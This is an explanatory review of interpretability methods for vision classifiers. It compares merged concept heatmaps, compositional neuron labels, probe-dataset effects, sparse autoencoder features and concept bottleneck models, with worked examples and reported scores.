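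Merging neurons that respond to the same kind of object can hide real differences between them. Achtibat and colleagues considered merging their channels for buttons and keys, but concluded that the channels were not redundant because the model uses them to tell laptops from remote controls. *NeurFlow* (2025) groups neurons by the kinds of visual feature they encode instead of by position, and allows for neurons that encode several. A language model that can process images then names each group. Grouping by feature should keep colour and texture apart more often than DCNE does, though it could still merge the two channels for round buttons.

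### Factorising activations instead

Before DCNE, Collins and colleagues introduced Deep Feature Factorization, which explains image classifiers by applying NMF to a layer's activations. It arranges the activations for a set of photographs in a matrix, where each row holds the values of all channels at one position in one photograph. For 60 photographs and a layer with 512 channels and 14 by 14 positions, the matrix would have 11,760 rows and 512 columns.

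| | Deep Feature Factorization | DCNE |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Activations of one layer | CRP maps of 300 neurons |
| Photographs per factorisation | Usually several | One |
| Rows of the matrix | Positions in the photographs | Neurons |
| Columns of the matrix | Channels | Pixels |
| A component | A mixture of channels | A pattern of pixels |

A component of Deep Feature Factorization is a mixture of channels, so it means the same thing in every photograph. A component that responds to heads highlights the head wherever it is, so no separate clustering step is needed. Collins and colleagues report that the method can take less than a millisecond per image for five components on a graphics processor, although their images were smaller than the bird photographs.

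The components often correspond to recognisable parts. In a set of photographs of a gymnast, a single component covered most of her body. With two components, her midsection was separated from her limbs. A third separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the balance beam. In photographs of cows, three components outlined the head, the neck and torso, and the legs with IoU scores of 0.41, 0.59 and 0.22. A model trained to outline these parts scored 0.42, 0.61 and 0.31. Deep Feature Factorization learned without part labels, though the researchers looked at five photographs to decide which component matched which part.

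Its maps are less suitable for small markings, since they have only as many cells as the layer has positions. A cell in a 14 by 14 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of a bird photograph, several times the width of a thin stripe. Its components also describe what the network responds to, whether or not this affects the prediction. DCNE's maps are finer and start from relevance to a particular class, so they are better suited to explaining why the network chose "Cedar Waxwing". However, DCNE is slower to compute and adds a clustering step that can go wrong.

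### How much quality do the ten maps keep?

DCNE had the second-highest mean IoU, after CRP-300, and Kondapaneni and colleagues describe the loss in quality as slight. They give the scores only in charts, where no method's overall average is above about 0.3. If a map and a mask are the same size, an IoU of 0.3 means that a little under half of each overlaps the other. The best maps therefore tend to be in roughly the right place, but their outlines are far from accurate.

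The paper's figure of 1/30 of the maps compares ten maps with the 300 of CRP-300. CRP can produce about 8,000 maps for one photograph, and ten is about 1/800 of those. The paper does not report how well the full set would score, though at the same threshold it would do at least as well as CRP-300. The "slight" loss therefore refers only to merging the 300 maps, and the loss from discarding the other 7,700 or so neurons is unknown.

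DCNE also did much better than CRP-10, so ten merged maps are better than the top ten from a ranking, but merging may not be necessary. One could instead sort the 300 neuron maps into ten groups and show one unmerged map from each. This set would also be diverse, and the reader could look up reference images for the neuron behind each map. Kondapaneni and colleagues did not test this simpler alternative. If it scored as well as DCNE, there would be little reason to use NMF.

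### More neurons help, but more components can hurt

Kondapaneni and colleagues varied the number of starting neurons and the number of components. With ten components, the mean IoU rose for every species as the starting set grew from 10 neurons to 300. Ten components can reproduce the maps of ten neurons exactly, so starting with 10 neurons should be roughly equivalent to CRP-10. The test ended at 300, and a larger starting set might do better but would take more computing time.

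For most species, the score rose only up to about 25 components, then fell as the number grew towards 250. The researchers chose ten, although it did not score best, to stay closer to their perception budget of about seven concepts for the reader.

More components can hurt because NMF computes all of them afresh each time instead of adding to the old ones. The four-pixel example shows the effect. With two components, NMF returns the wing and the belly. With one, the closest fit is about (1, 1, 0.62, 0.62), which covers both parts. If every pixel above zero counts as highlighted, the best-match scores are:

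| Expert mask | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|
| Wing only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Wing and belly together | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The second component doubles the score if the guide lists the wing as a separate feature, and halves it if the guide lists the wing and belly as one feature. The combined map is still available as a weighted sum of the two components, but the score uses only one map at a time.

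In general, even a weighted sum may not reproduce the earlier map. *Nested Nonnegative Cone Analysis* (Zhang, Lu and Marron, 2013) gives an example with six data points in three dimensions. The best solution with one component is a line, the best with two is a plane, and the line is about five degrees from the plane. Principal component analysis does not have this problem, since each larger solution contains all the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a variant of NMF that starts with the full data and removes one dimension at a time, so that every smaller solution lies within the larger ones. For the birds, this variant would make explanations of different lengths more consistent, but it would not stop a larger set from splitting a feature that the guide treats as a whole.

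With 300 components, NMF could return the 300 neuron maps and match the score of CRP-300. But the score fell as the number of components rose towards 250, which suggests that NMF was breaking the maps into fragments. The limit of 200 iterations may also have lowered the score, since larger factorisations can take longer to converge.

Collins and colleagues found a similar rise and fall, but with a peak at only three to five components. They attribute the fall partly to labels that were too coarse. In photographs of motorbikes, one component covered the top of the wheels and another the bottom, but both parts were labelled "wheel". Their peak is not directly comparable with the one at 25, because they scored each component by its best-matching part and averaged over components, so an extra component that matches nothing lowers the average. The bird benchmark averages over expert features,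 so a useless extra map does not by itself lower the score. If it penalised useless maps, the bird scores would probably also peak at fewer than 25 components.

In later work, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) also use ten concepts per class. Their paper, *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compares pairs of networks by factorising their activations. They chose ten to balance reconstruction accuracy against the amount of computation, without considering how many concepts a reader can handle. The agreement between the two studies is therefore not evidence that classes have about ten features.

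### Limits of the bird study

The scores come from one network, a ResNet-34, and five species of waxwings and sparrows. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest testing other datasets and vision transformers. The ranking of methods could well change, since Collins and colleagues found that their own factorisation matched labelled parts noticeably less well in a ResNet than in an older family of networks.

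The summaries of whole species are less convincing than the maps of single photographs. Each species has two to four expert features, but only one or two of its clusters align well with them. Some of the other clusters show sensible features that the annotations left out, while others are hard to interpret. Even the good matches overlap only loosely with the expert features. The paper uses a Bohemian Waxwing cluster as its example of a match with the white wing stripes, but on the chart for that species, the scale for average IoU between clusters and features ends at 0.16. The IoU is low partly because the stripes are thin and partly because the two stripes are split into separate maps.

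Some of the ten maps for a photograph highlight mainly the background. That could be a useful warning if the network relies on the background, but it could also be a by-product of NMF. NMF is fitted to reproduce the values in the neuron maps, so a faint pattern that covers a large area can take up one of the ten components even if it matters little to the prediction. This leaves fewer components for patterns that matter more.

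Methods that factorise activations can check for such by-products by rebuilding the activations from the components, passing them through the rest of the network and seeing whether the prediction changes. *FACE* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) builds this check into the factorisation by penalising components that alter the model's predictions. DCNE cannot run this check because its components are heatmaps, which the network's next layer cannot take as input. One could still remove the neurons whose maps most resemble a component and measure the effect, but Kondapaneni and colleagues did not try this.

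Showing only the most typical examples of a cluster can also hide differences. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) found this problem with NMF concepts when they compared two versions of a small network, with 94% and 98% accuracy, on handwritten digits. They illustrated each concept with the images that expressed it most strongly. These images were practically indistinguishable between the two versions, because the versions differed on images that the weaker one was less certain about. DCNE's five central maps per cluster could likewise conceal unusual cases, such as photographs in which the network mistakes a branch for a wing stripe.

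No birdwatchers or other users took part in the study, so it is unknown whether ten maps help people more than 300 maps or a single one. The researchers would like to find out whether DCNE can help teach people to tell similar categories apart. Some of them previously found simple heatmaps useful for this. A similar study of DCNE could show learners ten merged maps, ten neuron maps or one ordinary heatmap, then test them all on new photographs without maps.

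## How many concepts should describe a single neuron?

An explanation that shows only ten neurons still needs a description of each one. A single word is the easiest description to read, but few neurons match one word closely. Reported fit is better for methods that allow longer descriptions. Part of this improvement comes from having more candidate descriptions to choose from, as with sets of heatmaps.

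### One concept per neuron

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, gives each neuron one label:

1. It runs the network on a probe dataset, a collection of images in which people have outlined and named objects, parts, colours and other concepts.
2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. It enlarges the activation maps to the size of the images and marks the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
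4. It computes the IoU between the mask and each concept's outlines over the whole dataset, and names the neuron after the concept with the highest IoU.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per neuron with the most active regions highlighted. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the dataset has few words for simple patterns. The test covered only neurons for which raters had already agreed with a human-written label, so it left out the hardest cases.

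The method keeps only the best match, so a polysemantic neuron, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, gets a label for at most one of its meanings.

### Joining concepts into a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replace the single concept with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which covers every pixel labeled "water" or "river" but not "blue". They look for a good formula with beam search, which starts with the best single concepts, joins each to every other concept with AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. It then extends those ten in the same way until the formulas reach a maximum number of concepts.

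Suppose a neuron's mask has 100 pixels:

| Formula | Pixels covered | Of these, in the mask | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 150 | 60 | 190 | 0.32 |
| Water OR river | 190 | 85 | 205 | 0.41 |
| (Water OR river) AND NOT blue | 130 | 80 | 150 | 0.53 |

"River" adds 40 pixels, 25 of them in the mask. Excluding blue removes 5 pixels in the mask and 55 outside it. For the real neuron with this formula, the gains were much smaller. Its IoU was 0.14 for water, 0.15 with river added and 0.16 with blue excluded.

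Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, using 1,105 concepts. The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and they saw diminishing returns beyond ten. Much of the gain comes from the first few concepts. In a similar experiment, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, report a mean of 0.05 for one concept and 0.08 for up to three. Even 0.099 is a loose fit, since a formula and a mask of the same size would share about 18% of their pixels, compared with 11% at an IoU of 0.059.

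Neuron 106 shows what extra concepts can add. Its one-word label, "bullring", has an IoU of 0.05. Three concepts raise this to 0.12, and ten raise it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings. A person might just say "sports grounds other than football fields", but the search had no single concept for sports grounds in general. The neuron is therefore simpler than the formula's length suggests.

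### Does a longer formula describe the neuron better?

Mu and Andreas inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 neurons. They judged that 88 formulas made sense as a whole and that the other 40 neurons, or 31%, were polysemantic. In 28 of the 88, the concepts looked similar but had little in common in meaning. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes vertical rails.

Some formulas also predicted how the network would behave. One neuron that contributed to the class "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. When the researchers made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks. The label "water" alone would not have suggested this test. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the extra terms are right.

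The rise in average IoU is weaker evidence, because a longer maximum length also allows every shorter formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that the highest achievable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be of any length. They rewrite the measure as

IoU = I / (N + E)

where N is the size of the mask, I is the number of pixels the formula covers inside it, and E is the number it covers outside. If OR adds a concept with i new pixels inside the mask and e outside, the IoU becomes (I + i) / (N + E + e). This is an improvement whenever i/e is greater than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.059, one new pixel inside the mask for every 16 outside is enough.

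That threshold is low, but it is still more than ten times the value expected by chance, because the mask covers only 0.5% of all pixels. A common concept is unlikely to pass by chance, though a rare one might, and 12 of the 1,105 concepts have fewer than five examples.

Mu and Andreas also found that longer formulas are more often unique to one neuron. With one concept, only 42% of the labels in use belonged to a single neuron, and 15 neurons shared the label "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of formulas were unique. They see this as a sign that neurons are specialised. But there are about 12 billion ways to join three of the concepts, though many may be equivalent, so 512 neurons would probably share few formulas even if the added terms were noise.

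A fairer test would score each formula on new images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends keeping the images used for evaluation separate from those used to produce the explanation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) applies a similar rule while building its descriptions, which are weighted sums of concepts. It adds a concept only if the sum then correlates better with the neuron's activity on separate validation images. With human-provided labels, the average lengths were:

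| Network | Concepts per neuron |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, small images | 7.6 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, objects | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer), objects | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/32 (transformer), objects | 1.5 |

The lengths of these sums are the best evidence that one concept is too few to describe a typical neuron in a convolutional network and that ten is usually more than necessary. They don't apply exactly to logical formulas scored by IoU, because both the form of explanation and the measure are different.

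Other measures favour shorter descriptions. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) use detection accuracy, which is the share of images containing what a formula describes in which the neuron responds to it. Three-concept formulas scored higher than single concepts on IoU for 99.8% of the neurons in a ResNet-18, but the single concept scored higher on detection accuracy for 56%. When the researchers stopped the search as soon as detection accuracy no longer improved, 245 of the 512 neurons kept a one-concept label.

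But detection accuracy has the opposite bias. Suppose a neuron responds to 90% of cat pictures and 80% of car pictures, with equal numbers of each and no picture containing both. "Cat OR car" then scores 85%, less than the 90% for "cat" alone, even though it describes the neuron better. When concepts never appear in the same picture, the score for joining them with OR is a weighted average of their separate scores, so it can't exceed the highest one. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), which uses AUC, likewise found that the highest-scoring explanations usually name one narrow class, even though it allowed up to five. The best number of concepts therefore depends heavily on the measure.

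Long formulas can also suggest more precision than the data support. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts, under the usual restrictions on its form. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. For those neurons, the two formulas' average IoU differed by only 0.002 to 0.004. Most of these pairs used different concepts, so two descriptions with different meanings can fit a neuron almost equally well.

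Some terms have never been tested. For example, one neuron's formula was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". A reader might conclude that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no such images.

### Several ranges of activation

All these formulas describe the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations and ignore the rest. La Rosa and colleagues therefore split each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm, and search for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. Considering all five ranges, the researchers judged about 85% of neurons to be polysemantic, but caution that this judgement is subjective.

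The lower activation ranges also affect the network's predictions. Blanking out any one of the upper four ranges changed 12% to 14% of predictions, about the same as blanking out the top 0.5% of activations.

The mean IoU rose from 0.08 to 0.15, but most of the increase comes from the least informative ranges:

| Range | Mean IoU | Neurons with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
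| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

A default label is a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returns for untrained networks. In the highest activation range, which includes the activations earlier methods use, the IoU was 0.09, about the same as before. The clustered method therefore describes more of what a neuron does, but doesn't describe its strongest responses much better.

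This gives the reader much more to take in. A neuron now has up to 15 concepts instead of three, or about 11 without the default labels. At 11 per neuron, a layer of 512 neurons has roughly 5,600 concepts, compared with 512 for Network Dissection. Splitting the activations into even more ranges doesn't seem worthwhile, because the fit became slightly worse and less than about 30% of the labels were new.

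### Concepts outside the dataset

A formula can only use concepts that someone has outlined in the images. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, remove this restriction with a segmentation model that outlines whatever concepts a user lists. They keep the five ranges and the limit of three concepts, so the explanations don't get longer. On a scene classifier, the fit was about as good as with human outlines. In the highest range, the IoU was 0.079, compared with 0.070 with human outlines.

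The change of vocabulary made more difference for a bird classifier. The older method had no suitable outlines for bird photographs, so the researchers ran it on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes. The method gave some of the classifier's neurons labels such as "pool table" (IoU 0.33) and "car" (0.22). These scores are far above the usual average, so even a high IoU doesn't guarantee that a label is relevant to the network's task.

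With a list of concepts suited to birds, the mean IoU in the highest range was 0.077 instead of 0.052, although the two figures come from different images. The difference was much larger in a survey of 100 people, who rated how many of the concepts were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The average was 4.30 for the open-vocabulary formulas and 1.51 for the older ones, so choosing better words helped these readers without making the descriptions longer.

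Someone still has to choose the list of concepts. After looking at the images that activated one neuron, La Rosa and Gilpin added concepts for shops and shop windows, and the IoU rose. This correction is sensible, but the new label should be checked on images that weren't used to choose it.

The formulas also depend on the source of the outlines. On the same scene images, formulas from human and automatic outlines shared only 56% of their labels in the highest range. Some of the disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player".

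### A different dataset, a different label

The choice of images can completely change even a one-word label. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier with each of two labelled datasets, ADE20K and Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons, almost half. The table shows two neurons with similar labels, followed by three whose labels differ.

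| Neuron | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | 0.082 | Potted plant | 0.194 |
| 318 | Computer | 0.079 | TV | 0.251 |
| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | Horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | Bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | Pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Every label in the table passes Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. Someone who used only one dataset would have a short, clear label for neuron 239 and no sign that it was unstable.

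Neuron 239 may respond to both horses and pool tables. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this explanation but found that a label from one dataset usually had an IoU below 0.04 on the other. These low scores don't rule it out, because IoU also depends on how common a concept is. The neuron's mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels in either dataset. If horses took up only 0.01% of the pixels, their IoU could be at most 0.02, even if the neuron responded to every horse. Some concepts are much rarer in one dataset than in the other. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images.

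Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, such as photographs of birds for a bird classifier. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead measures the instability by repeating the labelling on resampled probe data. It gives each neuron a set of possible concepts, with a statistical guarantee on how likely the set is to include the true one. This makes the description longer again, but with a different meaning. "Horse OR pool table" means that the neuron responds to both, while a set containing the two means that either could be the right label. Resampling also can't reveal a concept that is missing from the original images, so a set based on ADE20K could still leave out the horse.

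## Do learned features need fewer concepts than neurons do?

A short description of a neuron usually matches its behavior only loosely, and a longer one is often only slightly more accurate. This may be because the neuron is the wrong unit to describe. Describing a neuron that responds to both cats and cars takes more than one word, whereas "cat" would be enough for a unit that responded only to cats. Explanations based on such units could be both shorter and more accurate.

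Researchers learn new features from a layer's activations, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In experiments, people have found these features somewhat easier to recognise than neurons, and a good SAE uses only a small fraction of its features for any one image. However, an SAE can have more features than the layer has neurons, so a person may have more to learn overall.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

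Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 responds to cats and cars, and neuron 2 responds to cats and dogs. Neither has an accurate one-word name, but combinations of the two do:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Car feature | Cat feature | Dog feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An SAE learns such combinations. Its encoder turns the layer's activations a into feature values h, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those values. In the version that De Santis and colleagues use, the two steps are

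h = ReLU(W_E (a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_D h + b_D

W_E and W_D are learned weights, b_E and b_D are learned constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the example, the encoder can compute the car feature as neuron 1 minus neuron 2, the dog feature as neuron 2 minus neuron 1, and the cat feature as neuron 1 plus neuron 2 minus 2. For the cat picture, this gives 0, 0 and 2. The decoder stores one pattern of neuron activity per feature, and the pattern for cats is (1, 1). It therefore returns 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2), the original activations.

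Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise, on average over the images,

loss = |a − â|² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m)

where m is the number of features. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the SAE could just as well describe the cat picture as a car plus a dog, since 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) is also (2, 2). Both descriptions have zero error, but the penalty is 2λ for the cat and 4λ for the car and dog. Another common design, the TopK SAE, keeps the K largest feature values and sets the others to zero.

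The set of all learned patterns is called the dictionary. It can contain more features than the layer has neurons, as in this example with three features and two neurons, provided that few features occur together. A picture of a car next to a dog would also produce (2, 2), and this SAE would wrongly report a cat.

### Concepts to learn and concepts to read

To follow the explanation of one image, a reader needs to understand only the features active for that image, but understanding the whole model requires learning every feature in the dictionary. In the example, the cat picture activates one feature instead of two neurons, but there are three features to learn instead of two neurons.

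De Santis and colleagues trained SAEs on three classifiers and give both counts:

| | Birds | Skin lesions | Everyday images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Features in the SAE | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Concepts after removal and merging | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Average active features per image | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |

The researchers removed features that were rarely active and had little effect on predictions, then merged features with nearly identical names. The bird classifier ended up with about half as many concepts as neurons, while the classifier for everyday images had about 30% more. These totals depend partly on the size of each SAE, which the researchers chose and limited to four times the size of the layer to keep labelling costs down.

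The number of active features also depends on what the SAE takes as input. The SAEs in the table describe whole images, but many others describe small patches. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) allowed 38 active features per patch, and most of their models divide an image into 196 patches. In principle, one image could then activate 7,448 of the 7,680 features. Neighbouring patches presumably share many features, but an image could still activate far more than 38.

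The penalty in the loss doesn't guarantee a short list either. In the bird study by Chiaburu and colleagues, SAEs with this kind of penalty had about half their features active at a time.

### Are learned features easier to recognise?

A shorter list helps only if people can understand what is on it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned features in three online experiments with 481 participants. They took 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and paired each neuron with a learned feature. They learned the features with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead of an SAE because NMF is more stable and its patterns, like the activations, can't be negative.

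For each neuron, the researchers collected the 300 images that activated it most, factorised the layer's activations for those images into ten features, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. Participants then saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or feature and nine contrasting images, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

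| Experiment | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar subjects in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, similar subjects in both sets | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with similar subjects in both sets because the original task allowed a shortcut. If one set shows fish and the other shows monkeys, a participant can choose the new picture of a fish without knowing which part of it matters. With similar subjects, the advantage of learned features grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. The advantage was also larger in deeper layers, where neurons tend to mix more meanings.

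The scores probably overstate how well people understood the neurons and features. Colin and colleagues (2026) repeated the original task with images that revealed almost nothing about the neuron, and participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50. This inflation should affect both neurons and learned features, so the difference between their scores is more trustworthy than either score.

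The experiments show that learned features are clearer than neurons, but not that an explanation needs fewer features than neurons. Participants saw only one of the ten features learned for each neuron. If a reader needed several of the ten to explain the neuron, the explanation would be clearer but longer.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a larger difference in DINOv3, a vision model trained without human labels. For each of 100 neurons and 100 SAE features, they used an image generator to make four pictures that activated it. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept. Neurons averaged 2.24 and SAE features averaged 2.90, and 28% of the neuron sets scored above 2.5, compared with 74% of the SAE feature sets. For one example neuron, the dataset pictures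 that activated it most also showed unrelated things.

This was a small pilot with a single automated rater. When four people rated pictures of SAE features made in the same way, their average ratings ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, so the ratings depend a good deal on the rater.

SAE features can have several meanings too. Zhou and colleagues show one that responds weakly to green courts with white lines and strongly to tennis balls. "Tennis ball" describes only its strongest responses, which is the same problem La Rosa and colleagues found with neurons.

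How clear the features are also depends on the model. In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, participants saw what activated an SAE feature and clicked where they expected it in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. Yet participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features. Models whose features covered small, distinct areas tended to score higher.

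### A classifier built from learned features

De Santis and colleagues used SAE features to build a Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM), which bases each decision on a few named concepts:

1. They train an SAE on a layer of an existing classifier.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that can process images, sees ten images that activate a feature and ten that do not, and names the feature.
3. The same model marks the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.
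4. A new layer learns to predict these marks, and a final layer learns to predict the class from the concepts.

The SAE features are not used directly because a name is only a guess about what a feature does. The new layer is trained on images that GPT-4.1 has checked for the named concept, so its output should match the name more closely.

The table compares the models' accuracy when about five concepts contribute to each decision. The two other concept models use concepts that a language model proposed in advance. The version of VLG-CBM used here checks every image for every concept, which was too resource-intensive for the everyday images.

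| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | Everyday images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.12% | 64.55% | not tested |
| LF-CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |

With five concepts per decision, M-CBM lost 3 to 4 percentage points of accuracy on birds and everyday images and almost 7 on skin lesions. Longer explanations helped little on birds, where accuracy averaged only 74.18% across settings from 5 to 30 concepts. On skin lesions, the average was 75.51%, nearly three points higher than with five concepts.

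These results suggest that concepts taken from a classifier are more useful for its task than concepts proposed without looking at the classifier. They don't show that five SAE concepts are better than five neurons, because none of the models compared uses named neurons.

A short list can make errors easier to find. In one example, M-CBM misclassified a skin lesion because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

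The concept names are only as reliable as GPT-4.1's labels, though. De Santis and colleagues compared those labels with human labels for bird attributes. GPT-4.1 agreed with 69% of the human labels when it saw 25 images at once, as in the main experiments, and with 74% when it saw one image at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels.

### Information leakage and random words

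Accuracy can also come from information leakage, which is information that concept values can carry beyond what the concepts' names describe. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage when the information is about the class, and inter-concept leakage when it is about other concepts.

Suppose a model has to tell apart four equally common species, two of which have yellow bellies. A correct yes or no for "yellow belly" halves the possibilities, which is 1 bit of information. But if the model gives the four species "yellow belly" scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.05, the exact score identifies the species, which is 2 bits. The extra bit is unrelated to whether the belly is yellow, and rounding each score to yes or no would remove it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round scores this way,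 known as hard concept bottleneck models (CBMs).

Leakage becomes more of a problem as the number of concepts grows. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with artificial data that the numbers of features and concepts strongly influence leakage. According to earlier work cited by De Santis and colleagues, random words can match the accuracy of real concepts once the number of concepts reaches about half the number of neurons in the layer, if the final layer can use all the concepts freely. M-CBM is above that level for birds (278 concepts for 512 neurons) and everyday images (2,648 for 2,048), so its limit on contributing concepts is essential.

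De Santis and colleagues tested how well the limit works by replacing every concept name in the bird model with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". GPT-4.1 marked the images to which each phrase seemed to apply, and the researchers trained the model as before. With three to five contributing concepts, the real names gave higher accuracy than the random phrases. With ten or more, accuracy was about the same.

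A rise in accuracy as explanations get longer may therefore have little to do with what the concepts mean. Even with few concepts, random words did much better than chance, so leakage may also account for part of M-CBM's 73.70%.

### Large dictionaries

A larger dictionary might contain a clean feature for every concept, but it also makes accidental matches more likely, as with large sets of heatmaps. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured this effect on the same bird photographs that Kondapaneni and colleagues used. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features and looked for the features that best matched each of 312 labelled attributes, such as a striped belly. They then subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

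For SAEs trained on CLIP, the adjusted score peaked at 256 or 512 features in two of the four designs. In TopK SAEs it kept rising up to 2,048 features, but another test gave reason to doubt this improvement. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. In TopK SAEs, this response peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply, probably because the larger dictionaries contained features that were merely correlated with an attribute. JumpReLU SAEs, another of the four designs, showed no such fall on birds. Overall, they recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

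Common measures of interpretability may not help in choosing an SAE's size. Klotz and colleagues found that one of them, the MonoSemanticity score, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the score was largely unrelated to how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from a description.

### Unstable features

The features in a dictionary can also change when researchers retrain the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two SAEs for a language model differed only in their random starting weights and shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. The proportion may differ for vision models, but the result suggests that a dictionary is not a definitive list of a model's concepts and that a second SAE could explain the same prediction with other concepts.

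Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the low overlap between features from different training runs matters less than it seems. The stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and each unstable feature has little effect by itself. Groups of unstable features also reflect low-dimensional structure that recurs across runs, so different features can describe the same structure. For unstable features, the group may therefore be a better unit of analysis than the single feature.

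### Concepts that need several features

An SAE can also split one concept between several features, so counting features can overstate the number of concepts. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, where one feature might respond to the stripes and another to the belly. They consistently matched attributes better when they allowed up to three features per attribute instead of one.

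Some concepts also vary continuously. InceptionV1 has neurons that each detect curves in a certain range of orientations, and an SAE divides these orientations among many features. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the network has a single concept, a curve whose orientation can vary. They propose block-sparse featurizers, which group features into blocks and limit the number of active blocks. The overall strength of a block shows whether the concept is present, and the pattern of values within it shows which variant. One such block covered curves of every orientation.

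Blocks also describe activations more compactly. If 30 of an SAE's 3,000 features are active, specifying which ones takes about 239 bits. If the same features form 1,000 blocks of three and ten blocks are active, specifying the blocks takes only about 78 bits. The values within the blocks take additional bits, but Fel and colleagues found that the total for DINOv3 was lower with blocks than with single features, and lowest with two to four features per block. Even when they allowed 16 features per block, the blocks effectively used only about three dimensions on average.

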